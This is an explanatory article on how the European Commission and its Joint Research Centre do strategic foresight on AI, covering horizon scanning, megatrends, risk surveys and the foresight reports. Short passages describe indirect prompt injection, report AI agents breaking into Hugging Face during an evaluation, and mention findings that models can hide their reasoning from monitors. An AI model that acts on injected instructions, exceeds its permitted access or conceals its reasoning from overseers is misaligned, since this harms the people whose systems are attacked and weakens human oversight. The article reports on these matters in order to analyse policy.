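# The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and EU strategic foresight on artificial intelligence

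## Who does foresight in the European Commission, and how

The European Commission is the executive arm of the European Union. It proposes EU laws, runs most of the EU's spending programmes and oversees how member states apply the rules. It also has a standing strategic foresight programme, which explores several possible futures in a structured way to inform present decisions. The programme's best-known product is the Strategic Foresight Report, which covers long-term trends. The Commission first issued it in 2020 and normally publishes it every year. Much of the programme's work concerns climate, ageing, security and democracy. Artificial intelligence (AI) comes up throughout, occasionally as the main subject but more often as one technology among several.

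Forecasters estimate what will happen, while people doing foresight set out several things that could happen and ask what each would mean for a choice they face now. The European Commission makes the same distinction and adds the aim of helping to "shape a preferable future". This makes foresight hard to evaluate, because a set of scenarios for 2040 doesn't turn out right or wrong the way a forecast of AI adoption in 2030 does. A fairer test is whether officials noticed something they would otherwise have missed, and whether they then acted on it.

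### The bodies and their division of labour

The Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport is politically responsible for foresight. The Secretariat-General, which coordinates the rest of the Commission, also coordinates its foresight work. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, supplies the methods and expertise. A Strategic Foresight Network connects both with the Directorates-General, the Commission's rough equivalent of ministries. The Directorates-General also run their own foresight projects, often with the JRC. One such project examined what new technologies could mean for the EU's internal security.

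The JRC's EU Policy Lab combines foresight with behavioural research, which studies how people act, and design, which develops policies around the people who will use them. It therefore both scans for new technologies and studies how people perceive and use AI. Its foresight arm is the Competence Centre on Foresight, which the JRC launched in June 2018 to run studies, workshops and training for other departments.

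Two foresight networks include members from outside the Commission. In the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), EU institutions and bodies, including the European Parliament, work together on foresight. The EU-wide Foresight Network brings together "Ministers for the Future", one from each member state, who meet informally at least once a year.

Political responsibility for foresight has changed since the programme began. In 2020, EUbusiness reported that Vice-President Maroš Šefčovič chaired a group of commissioners that dealt with both foresight and "better regulation", the Commission's term for its internal rules on preparing and evaluating laws. The two subjects now belong to different commissioners. *The new Commission needs better mechanisms to anticipate the crises to come*, published by the Brussels think tank the European Policy Centre, criticised the older arrangement.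 It called the JRC's brainpower unparalleled but said the JRC lacked agility and was too far removed from the Commission's leadership. It is not clear that moving foresight out of a vice-president's portfolio has brought the JRC any closer.

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is the regular collection and sorting of early signs of change that could matter for policy. The main exercise belongs to ESPAS, and the JRC leads it with the European Parliament's research service. It began as a nine-month pilot in 2022.

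"Scanners" supply the raw material. They are mostly officials and experts in EU institutions, with some from international organisations. They look for facts about new developments that seem different and potentially significant, and post them on Futurium, an online platform. *Peering into the Future* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reports nearly 200 scanners and more than 1,000 contributions.

At a monthly "sense-making" workshop, participants go through the new material, look for links across policy fields and imagine what larger developments the items might point to. In general use, a "signal of change" is a single early sign, such as a new product or practice. ESPAS calls this a "sign of new" and uses "signal of change" for a possible development that participants infer, partly by imagination, from several such signs.

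After several of these workshops (six in the ESPAS calendar for 2025), officials hold a "future impacts" workshop, where they narrow about 20 signals down to the three with the greatest potential impact. ESPAS publishes the results in a bulletin.

For the fourth bulletin of ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning*, published in November 2023, policymakers chose the three signals they saw as most important from a list of 19, first through a survey and then in a workshop. The three included "AI-generated worlds" but not another candidate, "AI in love and religion". The published procedure includes no estimate of how likely a signal is and no later check on which signals came true. ESPAS presents its write-ups as pointers to issues that may deserve a closer look, and the method can support little more than that.

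Past issues of ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning* also show a limit of the method. Eleven bulletins published between July 2022 and September 2026 presented 33 prioritised signals. Only two of these signals refer to AI in their titles, "AI-generated worlds" and, in March 2024, "artificial moral agents". None of the 18 signals since then does, though AI may well figure in the text of some, such as "the weaponisation of visual data". The most likely explanation is that scanners look for developments at the margins of current thinking, and by 2024 AI was no longer marginal. Horizon scanning can give a first warning about a technology, but it does not provide a continuing assessment once that technology is widely followed.

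### Megatrend analysis

Megatrend analysis starts with large, long-term global changes that are already under way. The JRC tracks 14 of them in the European Commission's *Megatrends Hub*, an online collection that includes ageing populations, resource scarcity, migration and the changing nature of work. Officials apply this list to the policy they are working on.

In the JRC's four-step workshop format, participants identify the megatrends relevant to their problem, work out the long-term consequences for it, draw the implications for policy, and then look for new policy options. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2023), a manual for officials who prepare laws, suggests spending half a day on this with four to eight colleagues from related fields and possibly outside experts. The results reflect the judgement of a small group, so their quality depends heavily on who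 takes part.

Suppose a department is preparing consumer rules for the "AI-generated worlds" of the 2023 bulletin. Participants would probably start with the megatrend on technology. They might add the one on new governing systems, because the JRC includes the decline of traditional media there, and the one on security, because it covers disinformation. Working through the consequences, they could find that consumers will often be unable to tell who made the setting in which they are buying something. The policy problem would then include the identity of the seller as well as misleading advertisements, and an option that dealt only with advertisements would look too narrow.

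On the Hub, the JRC covers AI under the megatrend "accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity" rather than giving it a megatrend of its own. Hyperconnectivity means the linking of people, devices and data through the internet. In a deck of workshop cards from about 2023, the European Commission named AI, machine learning, robotics and the Internet of Things as drivers of technological advance, and also mentioned the metaverse. By November 2025, the Commission's *Accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity* had dropped the metaverse and added generative AI, which it listed with neurotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and quantum computing. It had also added misinformation, technology addiction and the environmental footprint of digital infrastructure.

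Filing AI this way shows its connections to other issues, because officials read about it alongside Europe's dependence on foreign technology, the difficulty of regulating fast-moving fields and the effort to cut emissions. It also appears under other megatrends, with automation covered under work, autonomous weapons under security and biased automated decisions under governing systems. People who work on pensions or schools will therefore come across AI even if they don't read reports about it.

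The drawback is that AI becomes one item in a list. A reader cannot tell from the Hub whether AI is advancing faster than quantum computing, or whether it poses problems of a different kind. The Hub covers AI's effects on work, security and government on separate cards, and no card combines them. A megatrend is also, by definition, a long-term force that people can already observe, so the concept suits the gradual spread of a technology much better than a sudden jump in what it can do. None of the 14 cards mentions the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, or distinguishes frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) from ordinary automation. The card on work describes automation as replacing routine tasks and freeing people for complex and creative ones, but generative AI also does complex and creative tasks such as writing, drawing and programming.

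A further weakness is that much of the material linked from the main text on technology has not been kept up to date, though the text itself is recent. The newest AI entry in the European Commission's *EC work relevant to accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity* dates from 2020. The Commission's *Developments and Forecasts of Accelerating Technological Change and Hyperconnectivity* dates from June 2019 and lists "computer controlled-telepathy" among existing technologies. An official who follows the links for evidence on AI will find little from the years when the technology changed most.

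### Scenarios

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used alongside others and not meant as a forecast. Scenarios take more effort than the other two methods. A team conducts interviews, analyses trends and sometimes builds models, then drafts several scenarios and revises them with participants. The Competence Centre also uses Delphi surveys, in which experts answer a set of questions, usually over several rounds with feedback on the others' answers.

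The finished set allows stress-testing, which means checking whether a policy would still work under each scenario. To continue the invented example, imagine that the department favours a duty on anyone who creates an AI-generated world to label it as artificial. It tests the duty against three futures:

- A few large companies run nearly all such worlds. The duty works, because the authorities have only a few firms to supervise.
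- Cheap tools let anyone build a world anonymously. The duty fails, because the authorities cannot find most of the people it applies to.
- Consumers come to distrust artificial settings and pay for verified human ones. The duty adds costs for something the market already provides.

The department learns that the rule depends on there being few creators, without having to decide which future is most likely. It might then shift the duty to the platforms that host these worlds. However, the exercise tests the rule only against the three futures somebody chose, so it misses any possibility that nobody thought to include.

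Because good scenarios take time and money, the Commission advises officials to plan them well ahead or borrow existing ones, for example from climate or pensions policy. Borrowing is sensible, but borrowed scenarios keep the original team's assumptions about AI, and a pensions study may include very few.

### What weight each document carries

This work appears in documents of very different standing. Every JRC megatrend card carries a notice that the views expressed "do not represent the official position of the European Commission". The JRC's research reports, including its 2024 study of future risks, are also the work of researchers. Their authority rests on their evidence and methods, and they do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

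The Strategic Foresight Reports are communications, which are formal statements that the commissioners adopt together and address to the other EU institutions. A communication commits the Commission politically but places no legal duties on companies or citizens. Only legislation does that, and the Commission generally needs the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to agree to it.

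The two kinds of document often come in pairs. The European Commission's *Strategic Foresight Reports* collects the JRC studies behind the annual communications, with the methods and findings that fed into each. A warning about AI in one of those studies is a finding by researchers, which the Commission adopts as its own if it repeats the warning in the communication. Warnings may be left out for lack of space or lack of agreement. The studies' lower status lets researchers raise uncomfortable possibilities without 27 commissioners having to endorse them.

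### Where foresight enters the preparation of laws

Foresight became part of the better regulation guidelines in 2021, according to Anghel (2024), writing for the European Parliament's research service. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, that April, before the revised guidelines came out.

Course slides from EIPA, the European Institute of Public Administration, list three stages at which foresight can inform EU lawmaking. The annual Strategic Foresight Report can influence the Commission's work programme, and so which laws it proposes. Foresight can then inform the impact assessment, the study in which officials define a problem and compare ways of dealing with it. Years later, it can inform the evaluation of the law, when officials ask whether the law is still relevant and will remain so.

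Tool #20 of the toolbox covers the second and third points. For an impact assessment, officials first identify the relevant megatrends or scenarios and consider how these could change the problem. They then work out who would gain or lose, and adjust the policy's objectives. Finally, they design options that would still work as conditions change, and check whether any option could alter the trend. The last check matters for AI because a strict rule or a large subsidy can affect which systems companies build.

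The officials in charge largely decide how much of this to do. Impact assessments "should" take account of megatrends, while scenarios are optional. Officials are to answer the foresight questions "where relevant" and use the answers "in a proportionate way". The toolbox also includes a reminder that many of its tools are advisory. A department could follow the guidance by writing one paragraph on megatrends or by commissioning a full scenario study. If a proposal goes ahead without an impact assessment, as the rules allow in urgent cases, officials have no assessment in which to apply Tool #20.

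Those urgent cases have become a point of dispute. In its April 2026 communication *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook*, the Commission promised rules that "embed anticipatory and long-term considerations" and impact assessments for more of its proposals. More assessments would create more opportunities to use foresight. But the Commission also wants each assessment to concentrate on a few key impacts, and for the most urgent proposals it will accept a shorter analysis, which it may publish up to three months after the proposal. This analysis must at least define the problem, set out the chosen approach and assess the main impacts, including costs, benefits and consistency with climate goals, but it does not have to include foresight. The communication also uses the term "stress-testing" to mean screening existing laws for relevance and fitness for purpose, without using scenarios.

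A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law site, described the reform as lowering the standards to match and legitimise the Commission's growing habit of cutting impact assessments short. The practical concern for foresight is that long-term analysis is easy to drop when time is short, and the Commission can readily argue that time is short on AI. Tool #20 remains in the Commission's toolbox, but the Commission has said it will revise both the guidelines and the toolbox to fit the new approach.

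## What the JRC's forward-looking studies said about AI

The JRC published two long forward-looking studies that deal with AI. The 2024 study covers future risks of every kind, and the 2025 study covers only generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content. The 2024 study lists "loss of power by humans" among three risks that could be existential for humanity. That risk covers rights for animals as well as AI, and the JRC left the survey respondents who rated it to decide what it meant. The 2025 study deals much more directly with the technology and mostly describes trends that were already visible when it was published.

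### From signals to 40 risks

The Joint Research Centre's *Risks on the Horizon* (2024), by Stefan Muench and four colleagues, was a pilot meant to help decision makers prepare for dangers that ordinary risk assessment might miss. It drew on 20 signals from the ESPAS horizon scanning exercise, none of which is about AI itself. They include dream shaping, the sand crisis, the fungi economy and the metaverse.

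In workshops, disaster-risk professionals split into groups of four to six. Each group chose one signal and received a second at random. It then imagined a future in which both had come true, and wrote a newspaper headline from that future. The researchers turned these ideas into ten short fictional articles, which they called "snapshots of the future".

AI is central to two of the ten. In one, AI systems assemble and reinforce farm buildings in Austria, while activists worry about internet outages and about leaving decisions to autonomous systems. In the other, people delegate decisions to avatars that have learned from their email archives. One man loses a $2.6 million wine estate in a divorce case because his avatar relied on outdated emails.

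For each snapshot, participants then drew a "futures wheel", a diagram of knock-on effects. They worked out what the imagined change would lead to, what would follow from that, and the risk or opportunity that would result. More than 60 people produced over 350 of these chains of effects. The researchers merged 135 mentions of risks into 40 distinct risks and sorted them into ten clusters, such as "erosion of democracy" and "disrupted critical supply chains". They also identified 44 "potential future developments".

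The two stories yielded eight developments at this stage, and the JRC's descriptions of them do not mention AI. The farm story led to a less reliable internet, less connected societies, new local economies and more fragmented innovation. The avatar story led to businesses in the metaverse, niche thinking, dependency on critical resources and virtual democratic processes. None of the developments was about delegating decisions to machines, although one of the stories was about a machine making a ruinous decision for its owner.

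### What "loss of power by humans" covers

None of the 40 risks has AI in its name. "Loss of power by humans" belongs to a cluster called "end of dominance of humans", together with inefficient decision-making and a slow pace of technological innovation. The JRC does not define the risk separately, so readers have to infer its meaning from the text on the cluster.

That text describes two ways human dominance might end. Animals and ecosystems could gain legal rights, perhaps even political representation, which would restrict how people live. People could also come to depend too heavily on technology, particularly AI. The JRC warns that AI could "shift power dynamics" if it surpasses human capabilities. The threats it lists include loss of control, autonomous weapons, manipulation, discrimination and effects on work.

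However, when the JRC traces how particular developments could lead to loss of power, it explicitly links that risk to animal rights, while it links AI mainly to hidden bias and poor decisions. In its conclusions, it presents loss of power as a possible consequence of protecting nature, since strong rights for nature would make it harder to grow food, build houses and travel. It makes no similar argument about advanced AI.

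Some respondents evidently did think of AI. They commented that people could manage the risk by deactivating machines and by limiting animal rights, which are a human creation. The remark about machines is right only if people would notice the problem in time and still be able to act, and those who worry about losing control of AI dispute that assumption.

In a July 2024 article on the study, the EU Policy Lab called the risk "the loss of human autonomy". That name fits a danger from technology better than one from animal rights, but the respondents had rated the risk under its earlier wording.

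### The Delphi survey

The JRC received answers from 92 people, 68 of whom completed every question. Of the participants, 45% worked in the public sector, 28% in academia, 12% in private companies and 14% in non-governmental or other organisations. About 62% had at least five years' experience dealing with risks. The JRC does not report how many knew much about AI.

Respondents rated each risk for scope and severity, on scales the JRC took from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The scope scale runs from personal and local to global, trans-generational (affecting several generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all generations). The severity levels are imperceptible, endurable (still significant harm) and crushing (death or a completely ruined life).

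The JRC classified each risk by the most common answers about its scope and severity. A risk is "globally catastrophic" if its scope is at least global and its severity at least endurable, and "existential" if its scope is pan-generational and its severity crushing. The scores for loss of power and several other risks to which AI could contribute were as follows.

| Risk | Most common scope | Most common severity | JRC classification |
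|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of power by humans | Pan-generational (53%) | Crushing (50%) | Existential |
| Slow technological innovation | Trans-generational (42%) | Endurable (55%) | Globally catastrophic |
| Technology dependency between countries | Global (71%) | Endurable (57%) | Globally catastrophic |
| Loss of privacy | Global (37%) | Endurable (67%) | Globally catastrophic |
| Cybercrime | Global | Endurable (58%) | Globally catastrophic |
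| Inefficient decision-making | Local (45%) | Endurable (58%) | Less serious |
| Unemployment | Local (48%) | Endurable (73%) | Less serious |
| Discrimination | Local (38%) | Endurable (72%) | Less serious |

Loss of power was only narrowly rated existential. Half of those who rated its severity chose "crushing", or between 34 and 46 people, depending on how many answered that question. Respondents agreed much more on environmental degradation, which 68% called pan-generational and 80% called crushing.

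Environmental disasters, the third risk on the existential list, does not meet the JRC's own rule. Respondents most often rated its scope as trans-generational (48%), and only 25% chose pan-generational. The published figures therefore support two existential risks, including loss of power.

The category below is too broad to be of much use, because it includes 29 of the 40 risks and groups price-fixing by cartels with armed conflict. The low rating for unemployment is also hard to apply to AI, because respondents rated unemployment in general and might have answered differently about a technology that replaced workers in many countries at once.

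### What the ratings can show

The JRC did not ask how likely each risk was or when it might occur. It argued that very serious risks call for preparation whatever their probability, and that crises can develop unexpectedly. This is a reasonable case for listing dangers but a poor basis for deciding which ones to spend money on, because a nearly impossible event can rank above a nearly certain one.

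Respondents also said they had too little context to judge scope and severity. The JRC says it withheld context deliberately to avoid steering them, and could add more in future. The lack of context matters a great deal for loss of power, because one respondent could have been rating a world where animals have votes and another a world run by machines. The figures show that about half of a mixed group of risk professionals thought a loss of human power, however they understood it, would be terrible and lasting, but they don't estimate the danger from AI.

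The researchers present the snapshots as possible futures, without claiming that they are likely. They admit that the logic in some of them "is a stretch", because combining two random signals was difficult. But they argue that real crises are also awkward and unplanned, and that futures wheels can identify developments that linear thinking or probability-based methods would miss. Each snapshot comes with published examples of the trend behind it. The researchers also compared their framework with existing literature and found no major gaps.

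These arguments justify using fiction to find risks but give much less support to the scores, because a plausible story about a risk is not evidence of how severe it would be. The JRC treats the absence of "insignificant" ratings as a sign that its method is robust, yet it concedes that the survey steered participants towards catastrophic and existential risks.

Other researchers have used a Delphi survey to ask about AI more directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports three rounds in late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks. The experts estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They expected some of the most severe harm to come from dangerous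 capabilities, competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power.

These figures are also opinions, and AI experts may have biases that a broader panel lacks. The financial threshold is low enough that one very costly cyberattack could meet it. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* names the technology, sets a period and describes what would count as a catastrophe, so people can compare its estimates with events in 2030, which they can't do with the JRC's scores.

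The JRC's study is more useful for discussion, and the JRC has mainly used it that way. The European Commission offers workshop instructions based on it for exploring a "polycrisis", in which several crises occur together. A department using this material to examine AI would have to supply most of the content about AI itself.

### The *Generative AI Outlook Report*

The JRC launched its first outlook report on generative AI in Brussels on 13 June 2025, according to the event notice *GenAI* (Güell Paule, 2025). The *Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025) covers technology, the economy, society and regulation, with a closer look at healthcare, education, science, cybersecurity and the public sector. Dozens of JRC researchers contributed, and the editors used the JRC's own AI service to combine their contributions and make the style consistent. Most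 of the report surveys current evidence, and only one of its 31 sections is about emerging technological trends.

Abendroth Dias and colleagues counted over 72,000 organisations that do research, file patents or run businesses in generative AI. China had 60% of them, the United States 12% and the EU 7%. The EU ranked second in the world for academic publications but accounted for only 2% of patent filings, and its start-ups raised far less venture capital than American ones.

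Counting organisations gives a university group the same weight as OpenAI. That is why China appears so far ahead, even though the researchers describe the United States as the centre of commercial innovation. The figures are a better guide to how many organisations take part than to who builds the most capable models. The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* makes this less clear still by giving the 7% as the EU's share of "activities".

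The JRC expected substantial productivity gains and new jobs, but also wider skills gaps, disinformation and over-reliance on AI in schools. It named energy demand and cybersecurity among the most critical near-term challenges. The section on security is the most concrete, describing attacks such as "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or file. A model that reads them while doing another task for its user may leak private information or recommend a fraudulent product. The danger grows as people let AI systems browse and act for them.

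### Its expectations and AI in late 2026

In their section on trends, Abendroth Dias and colleagues named four developments: agents, models that combine several kinds of data, better reasoning, and explainability, meaning a system's ability to give understandable reasons for its output. They expected the rapid pace to continue in the short term. They did not attach probabilities to these trends, so any comparison with later events can only be rough.

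The studies have proved most accurate about agents, which they described as systems that pursue goals, correct their own mistakes and carry out complex work with little supervision. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks assigned to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

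The JRC also asked who would be responsible when an independent system caused harm, and suggested that the EU might have to rethink its liability rules. That question is now before a court. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The JRC's passage on agents raised privacy, cybersecurity and governance issues, but did not discuss agents that evade the limits their developers set.

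The studies also correctly predicted disputes over expertise and authorship in science, citing Google's AI "co-scientist". In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 of its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system. CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said it was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. The case shows how hard it can be to establish who made a discovery when an AI system took part.

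Explainability has fared worst of the four advances that the JRC researchers said new models were beginning to show. They wrote that together these advances would "ensure transparency". In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. Better reasoning has therefore come with less transparency in some respects. Elsewhere in the section the JRC calls explainability a growing need, which is more accurate.

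A JRC study from 2020 shows how quickly an assessment of AI can become outdated. In it, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo assessed AI for AI Watch, the Commission's AI monitoring service, using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from basic research to a product proven in use. They found that AI was most mature at narrow tasks and much less mature at tasks that needed general abilities. Their examples included virtual assistants. OpenAI released ChatGPT, an assistant for open-ended requests, in November 2022, and by September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users.

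## AI in the Strategic Foresight Reports since 2020

The Commission has issued a Strategic Foresight Report for each year from 2020 to 2023 and one for 2025. None of the first four had AI as its theme. In the 2025 report, the Commission discussed bioweapons, misaligned models and superintelligence, and called for Europe to build more of the most advanced AI itself.

### The reports of 2020 to 2023

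The Commission wrote the 2020 report during the coronavirus pandemic and organised it around resilience. According to EU Reporter's *Commission unveils its first Strategic Foresight Report*, the Commission examined the EU strengths and weaknesses that the pandemic had revealed in four dimensions: social and economic, geopolitical, green and digital. AI belongs to the digital dimension.

The 2021 report was about the EU's "capacity and freedom to act" up to 2050. *Strategic Foresight Report*, a summary by the bank Santander, lists digital hyperconnectivity and technological change among the trends the report covered, along with climate change, pressure on democracy and shifts in the global order and population. The Commission proposed ten areas of action, including strengthening Europe's capacity in data management, AI and other cutting-edge technologies, out of concern that Europe had too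 little AI of its own.

The Commission adopted the 2022 report, on the green and digital transitions, on 29 June that year, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's web page *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*. The 2022 report examined how digital technologies could help cut emissions and how to limit the energy they use. The 2023 report dealt with sustainability and people's wellbeing. The Commission did not make AI one of its areas of action in either year.

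The Commission published no Strategic Foresight Report in 2024, the year its term ended and a new one began. The next report came more than two years after the 2023 edition. Generative AI came into mass use during that time, so no edition of the Commission's main publication on long-term change appeared while many officials were first using the technology.

### AI in the 2025 report

The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (September 2025) is about "resilience 2.0", by which the Commission means preparing for shocks in advance instead of reacting to each one. It contains a vision of the EU in 2040, a survey of trends and eight areas of action. The Commission singled out AI from other new technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology, because AI has consequences for every kind of human activity. The report therefore gives AI more prominence than the Megatrends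 Hub, where it is one item in a list.

The Commission called AI a "force multiplier" that gives people knowledge and capabilities once available only to governments or experts. Its examples included advanced bioweapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous surveillance. It added that a few global companies now influence both research agendas and policy, which makes it harder to separate commercial from public power. It wrote that all this called for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes", but did not describe any of the extremes.

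The evidence behind the passage is uneven. The Commission cited the World Health Organization on AI in healthcare, the International Energy Agency on energy, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, on disruption to jobs. Its source for the claim about bioweapons and cyber capabilities was *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei knows the technology well, but his essay is mainly about the good that powerful AI could do, and his company sells AI. Tests of what models can help people do would have been much better evidence.

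None of the report's 57 footnotes cites *Risks on the Horizon* or the *Generative AI Outlook Report*, although the JRC had launched the second only three months earlier. The Commission cited JRC work on resilience, migration and strategic autonomy. It also cited its own study of new technologies and internal security, but to support a point about criminals smuggling raw materials. The JRC's findings on AI may still have reached the drafters through internal consultations, which the Commission lists among its sources, but nothing in the text shows that they did.

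Horizon scanning contributed little on AI either. Four boxes in the report present signals from the ESPAS exercise, and only one involves AI. It describes how companies or politicians might steer political behaviour by combining language models with "neural data", which wearable devices collect from a person's nervous system. The other three concern raw materials, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight into space to cool the planet) and life deep underground and in the ocean.

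The box accompanies a passage on democracy, in which the Commission wrote that campaigns using deepfakes or AI-generated news can already weaken governments, destabilise markets or influence elections. Its examples were foreign interference and the misuse of social media in recent elections in some member states. Those cases show that disinformation is a problem, but not how much AI adds to it. The Commission also thought that AI could make democratic processes more efficient, transparent and inclusive.

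The recommendations on advanced AI are more specific. The Commission wants developers to be able to build frontier AI safely in Europe, and it wants the EU to assess and reduce the risks of "misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the most advanced AI models". A model is misused when people employ it to do harm, malfunctions when it fails at its task, and is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment is the closest the Commission came to the "loss of power by humans" in the JRC's 2024 study, but the Commission did not explain misalignment or say how such a risk might develop. It called the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, a promising safety standard.

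### Where the aims conflict

The Commission listed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among "new controversial technologies" that call for a precautionary approach and international governance. The list also includes human augmentation, advanced ocean exploration and solar geoengineering. In the paragraph before the list, however, the Commission recommended financial support and simpler regulation for strategic projects, including "the most advanced European foundational AI models". These are large general models that companies build other products on.

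Governments could keep solar geoengineering at the research stage while they decide whether anyone should use it. Doing the same with superintelligence would be much harder, because it would probably come from further work on the kind of model the Commission wants to support. A precautionary approach would then require the EU to decide at what level of capability it would switch from encouraging developers to restraining them, but the Commission did not propose one.

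There is a reasonable argument for pursuing both aims. The Commission wrote that the EU must be able to influence how companies build technology and "what goals they optimise for". A government with no advanced developers on its territory has less expertise and fewer ways to exert that influence. European companies working under EU rules might also show that careful development can succeed commercially.

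Whether supporting a European AI company gives the EU both safety and influence depends on how long thorough testing delays the company's models. If the delay is only a few weeks, the EU can probably have both. If it is a year, the company will either fall behind and lose the influence that justified supporting it, or cut back on testing and become one more competitor in a race. The Commission asked policymakers to identify trade-offs early, but it did not mention the one between speed and safety in AI. Its examples were supply-chain efficiency against strategic autonomy, and new digital technologies against energy consumption.

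The plan to set global standards faces a similar difficulty. The Commission wants the EU to work with like-minded partners on rules for AI while relying less on foreign suppliers. It noted that three American companies, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, control around 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure. While this lasts, the EU is asking companies it depends on to accept its rules, and the US government may see the push for autonomy as a trade dispute. More European infrastructure, such as the planned AI gigafactories (very large computing centres for training models), would reduce the dependence, but only after years of investment.

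In its vision for 2040, the Commission describes Europeans "enjoying rewarding work", and it proposes large-scale retraining and education in the use of AI to prepare them for several career changes. These plans also rest on the untested assumption that new jobs will appear that people can do better or more cheaply than machines. There might be few such jobs in one of the extreme scenarios the Commission asked others to consider, and the EU would then need to think more about how people without work receive an income. The Commission called for reflection on a new social contract and a shift away from taxing labour, but it did not connect either idea with AI.

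### A report without scenarios

The Commission described the 2025 edition as "a transitional one" and promised that, from 2026, a full foresight process would support the reports, including the exploration of alternative futures. This explains why the 2025 edition called for extreme scenarios but contained none. Officials who wanted to test an AI policy that year therefore had no scenarios from the report to use.

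The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society. Its main criticism, in *Opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee* (2026), was that the report was "too close to existing political trajectories". It argued that megatrends mostly extend existing developments into the future and can therefore miss sudden changes. The EESC adopted the opinion in March by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions.

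The European Economic and Social Committee asked for a small set of contrasting scenarios, for instance one optimistic, one pessimistic and one highly disruptive. It wanted the Commission to test proposals such as technology sovereignty against unlikely but serious events, including the rise of a "tech titan". It also asked the Commission to publish how it had identified and challenged its assumptions, what tools it had used, and how each policy option had performed under each scenario. This would let outsiders judge whether the scenarios had influenced the recommendations.

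The EESC was right about method, and its objection applies especially to AI, where capabilities can change a great deal between annual reports. Its comments on technology were more conventional. It complained that the Commission had not openly acknowledged that the EU lagged its competitors in some areas, and had neglected the risk of failing to develop and scale new technologies. The Commission had in fact conceded that the EU's model can hinder innovation and that entrepreneurs have limited access to risk capital. The EESC named AI only once, when it proposed testing whether the EU's own administration could cope with AI in regulatory and executive work. It did not discuss misalignment or superintelligence, both of which the Commission had briefly mentioned.

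The European Commission replied in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), a short follow-up document. It repeated that scenarios would inform the reports from 2026 onwards. It did not say it would test policies against the scenarios or publish the method, the more demanding parts of the request. It only took note of a group of recommendations on topics including the EU's technology gaps and the effects of regulation on competitiveness, adding that its list of action areas was not exhaustive. It agreed that the institutions should cooperate closely on foresight and pointed to the existing work of ESPAS.

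### The 2026 report

The first report under the new approach is to cover the EU's long-term role in the world. The Commission invited evidence from 11 December 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation. The page lists the report as in preparation, the last documented stage, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December 2026. The 2022 and 2025 editions came out earlier in the year, in June and September respectively.

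There is therefore no official text on AI to assess, but some of the preparatory discussion is public. Michael Strange, a researcher in international relations, took part in round tables in Brussels with academics, artists, consultants and people from civil society. In Malmö University's *The future of the EU, our species, and an AI overload*, he recalled that AI was a recurring theme, with participants discussing how the EU could gain a global voice in AI development and what AI meant for political stability and disinformation. Strange's own group worked on a future with stronger cities, regions and interest groups. He said people at other tables were more convinced by growing rivalry between the United States and China, or by "some kind of AI overlord".

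His account suggests that the organisers left room for extreme ideas, but it does not show whether any of these ideas made it into a draft. To test a policy against the idea of an AI overlord, policymakers would also need to know how the system gained power, who could have stopped it and when.

CFG supplied more developed ideas in its *Call for evidence for the EU’s Strategic Foresight Report 2026*, submitted on the last day of the consultation. It argued that the EU should use its large consumer market and its experience in making rules, rather than try to match the technological output of the United States or China. For example, the EU could require companies to guarantee a supply of frontier models and computing power in return for access to its market. CFG based this on its own scenarios, in which Europe cannot count on access to the most capable models if tensions with the United States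 and China rise, even within existing alliances.

CFG also wanted Europe to invest in verification technology. States that agree to limit AI development need a way to check whether the others comply, but much of the important work happens in software that outsiders cannot see, so CFG proposed building the checks into hardware. Europe could then supply technology that rival powers need if they want to cooperate without trusting each other.

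This approach would avoid part of the conflict in the 2025 report, because Europe could contribute to safety without first catching up in capability. But it assumes that Europe can credibly threaten to restrict suppliers' access to its market, and that threat becomes less credible as European companies and public services come to depend on those suppliers' frontier models. Verification would also require cooperation from the countries that design and make advanced chips, and Europe cannot compel them to cooperate.

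### Scenarios for research and innovation

*The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) develops three scenarios to explore deep uncertainties about how AI will advance and what this could mean for European research and innovation. The Publications Office of the European Union, which publishes for all the EU institutions, issued the 42-page study in May 2026 as the final part of a series.

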